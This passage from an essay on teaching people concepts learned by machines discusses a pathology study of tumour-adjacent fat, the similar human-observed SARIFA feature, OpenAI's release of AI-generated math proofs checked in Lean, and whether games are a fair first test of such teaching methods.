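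The planned main analysis grouped patients who had TAF in several places with the widespread cases, and gave a smaller ratio of 1.55 (1.07 to 2.25). TAF had no visible effect when it was in one place (ratio 0.91) or in several places (1.00). The paper calls the link with survival quantity-dependent, but on these numbers only widespread TAF seems to matter.

The pathologists met to settle the cases they had disagreed on, and the survival analysis used the final scores. They had initially agreed on 72% of the 258 classifications, so they settled the other 72 or so together. The results therefore measure how well two pathologists do jointly, which may be better than either can do alone.

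### What survival can and can't check

Later outcomes are the best substitute for an answer key in much of medicine, because they don't depend on the machine's output. But they take years to collect. The tumours dated from 2013 to 2015, and the researchers followed the patients' records until December 2021. An experimenter who started with new patients would have to wait that long to score the test.

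A patient's outcome is also weak evidence of whether the pathologists classified that patient correctly. Sixty per cent of the patients with widespread TAF were still alive after two years, but this doesn't mean they had been misclassified. The classifications can only be judged by the pattern across many patients. By a standard formula, detecting a hazard ratio of 1.55 with 80% power takes about 175 deaths. This study had 123, because the researchers had planned for a ratio of 2.5. Comparing trained with untrained pathologists would take far more deaths, because the difference between two hazard ratios is harder to measure than either one.

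People may also die of other causes. The records attributed only 36 of the 123 deaths to the cancer, though L'Imperio and colleagues warn that the records may have missed some. For those 36 deaths, the main analysis gave a ratio of 1.86, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 3.62, a range that includes no effect.

Treatment can hide a correct prediction or create a false one. If doctors give stronger drugs to patients whose tumours look dangerous, and the drugs work, a truly dangerous feature will seem harmless. *Interpretable survival prediction* lists treatment as an important confounder that is hard to control for. It also offers several explanations for TAF's link with survival. Fat near the tumour might be a sign of obesity or bowel disease, fat cells might help the cancer grow, or TAF might just reflect the irregular edge of an invasive tumour. A pathologist can use TAF without knowing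 which explanation is right, but if nobody knows why it predicts survival, it may fail without warning in new patients.

L'Imperio and colleagues describe the study as the first validation of human experts learning from machine learning in pathology. It shows that two experts could score the feature consistently and that their scores predicted survival. It is weaker evidence that they learned the feature from the machine, because it had no pre-test and no untrained comparison group. Experienced pathologists might have noticed that tumours surrounded by fat looked dangerous before they saw any of the machine's examples. Both participants were authors of the paper, so they knew what result the team hoped to find.

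### A feature that people had found too

Pathologists had already noticed places where tumour cells directly touch fat cells, without the usual supporting tissue between them. These are called *stroma areactive invasion front areas*, or SARIFA. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* reports that people identified SARIFA by looking at slides, independently of the work on TAF, and that the two features are strikingly similar.

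The machine and the pathologists could hardly have copied each other's mistakes, so their agreement strengthens the medical claim that contact between tumour and fat matters. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a 2026 meta-analysis of the human-observed feature, also reports substantial overlap with TAF. But every study it includes was retrospective, so problems such as confounding by treatment could affect all of them.

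This weakens any claim that people needed the machine, since at least one group of pathologists found nearly the same thing without it. The two pathologists in Italy still might not have found it on their own, but the case shows how hard it is to judge novelty in a field without a complete record of what its experts have noticed. Chess databases contain millions of moves, whereas a pathologist's impression that fat near a tumour is a bad sign may never have been written down.

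*Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) later examined what else such systems rely on, using data from over 4,000 patients in four international groups. Tumours in direct contact with fat were more common among patients the machine rated as high-risk, but so were several signs that pathologists have long used, including spread to the lymph nodes. Much of what a medical system has learned may therefore be familiar to doctors, so a lesson drawn from it needs to be tested against a comparison group to show that it adds anything.

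### Proofs that few people understand

Mathematics lies between games and medicine. Its rules are fixed, and a computer can check a proof with near certainty, but new problems take a lot of work to produce and nobody has a list of the ideas worth learning. King notes that mathematicians establish claims by proof, whereas other scientists need physical experiments. So in principle, a learner needn't worry about learning a false theorem from a machine.

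On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. A typical result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Many but not all of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step.

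*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned that some unchecked results could contain errors, and within days withdrew three manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. A smaller release in August had avoided this problem. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten of its proofs were fully formalised, with no step left unproved.

Lean certifies only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem as mathematicians meant it. Without a Lean version, experts have to read the argument, and major results usually take months or years to review, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

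Readers can also learn nothing from a certified proof. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of its writer who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, if a journal had sent it to him as an editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". This is one reader and one paper, but an expert like him should have had the best chance of learning from it.

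Many mathematicians object to the release for related reasons. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao shared a statement from a group that called for a science centred on human understanding. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes a passage in which OpenAI acknowledges "difficult questions" about how AI can support mathematical understanding. OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding major results produced by AI.

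There is little evidence so far that mathematicians have learned reusable ideas from these proofs, although a few days is too short a time to expect much. The closest claim is about an earlier result, an OpenAI model's disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that this "has already inspired further developments". OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and those developments may not involve learning a concept, because a mathematician can cite the theorem and build on it without understanding its proof. Better evidence would be someone using the proof's method on a problem the model hadn't solved.

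The new release could support a proper experiment, because a family may contain a main result and its consequences. An experimenter could teach one group of mathematicians the central idea of a main proof and tell another group only that the theorem is true. Both groups would then try to prove the consequences as held-out items, and Lean could check their formalised answers. The groups would have to work without AI, and the experimenter would have to exclude anyone who had already read the manuscripts.

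Even then, a specialist could prove the result by a familiar method instead of the taught idea, and Lean would accept the proof because it accepts any valid argument. Judges would have to decide whether each proof used the idea, without knowing which group it came from. A proof checker handles the machine's errors better than any substitute in medicine, but measuring what people have learned still takes human judgement.

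### Are games a fair first test?

One view is that experiments should start with games because the rules never change, good answers are available and new puzzles are plentiful. If champions can't learn a machine's concept under those conditions, doctors, whose feedback is slow and unreliable, seem unlikely to do better. King gives this view some support by arguing that science, like chess and Go, is abstract, that its problems are restricted in scope, and that nature, unlike an opponent, doesn't try to deceive anyone.

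The retinal experiment does not fit this view well. Novices learned in 15 minutes to do something no ophthalmologist could do, while the grandmasters still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves after hours of work. A teacher can point to a dark ring in a photograph, but an idea in chess may depend on what happens eight moves later. If people failed to learn such an idea, that would be little evidence about whether doctors can learn a visible sign. It would be a stronger reason to doubt that they can learn concepts that also depend on long chains of consequences, such as how to order a series of treatments.

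The opposing view is that games make success look too easy, because they favour concepts that are clearly defined, easy to check and close to what experts already practise. Grandmasters already train by solving puzzles, but most professions have no equally compact way to present a problem and its solution. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that teaching machine knowledge in other fields may require new language, which they avoided by relying on champions' ability to find patterns in examples. The planning strategy that people learned from a game gave them only a small advantage when they planned a road trip.

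But the medical studies also selected for clearly defined concepts. TAF fits in a small patch of tissue, and the retinal researchers kept only differences that software could measure. If a network relied on a subtle combination of hundreds of details, neither method would make that combination teachable. So this kind of selection probably affects most research on teaching people concepts from machines, whether or not it uses games.

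Experimenters can test the two views by comparing the same teaching methods in several fields. If adding an explanation to a set of examples raised scores by 10 points in chess, 8 in reading retinal photographs and 9 in classifying tumours, that would suggest games are a good guide to what works elsewhere. If the changes were 10, 1 and −3 points, success in chess would be weak evidence that a method works in medicine. And if a method repeatedly failed in chess but worked in both medical tasks, failure in games would be weaker evidence against a method than the first view assumes.

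Experimenters could also make a game more like open-ended work, changing one property at a time. They could make a fifth of the machine's example solutions wrong, delay feedback by a week, or draw the test positions from a different kind of game, while still using the true answers to score the tests. If a 10-point benefit stayed near 8 points under each of these conditions, it would be more reasonable to expect it in a hospital. If it disappeared when the machine made mistakes, the original result probably depended on the machine being almost always right.
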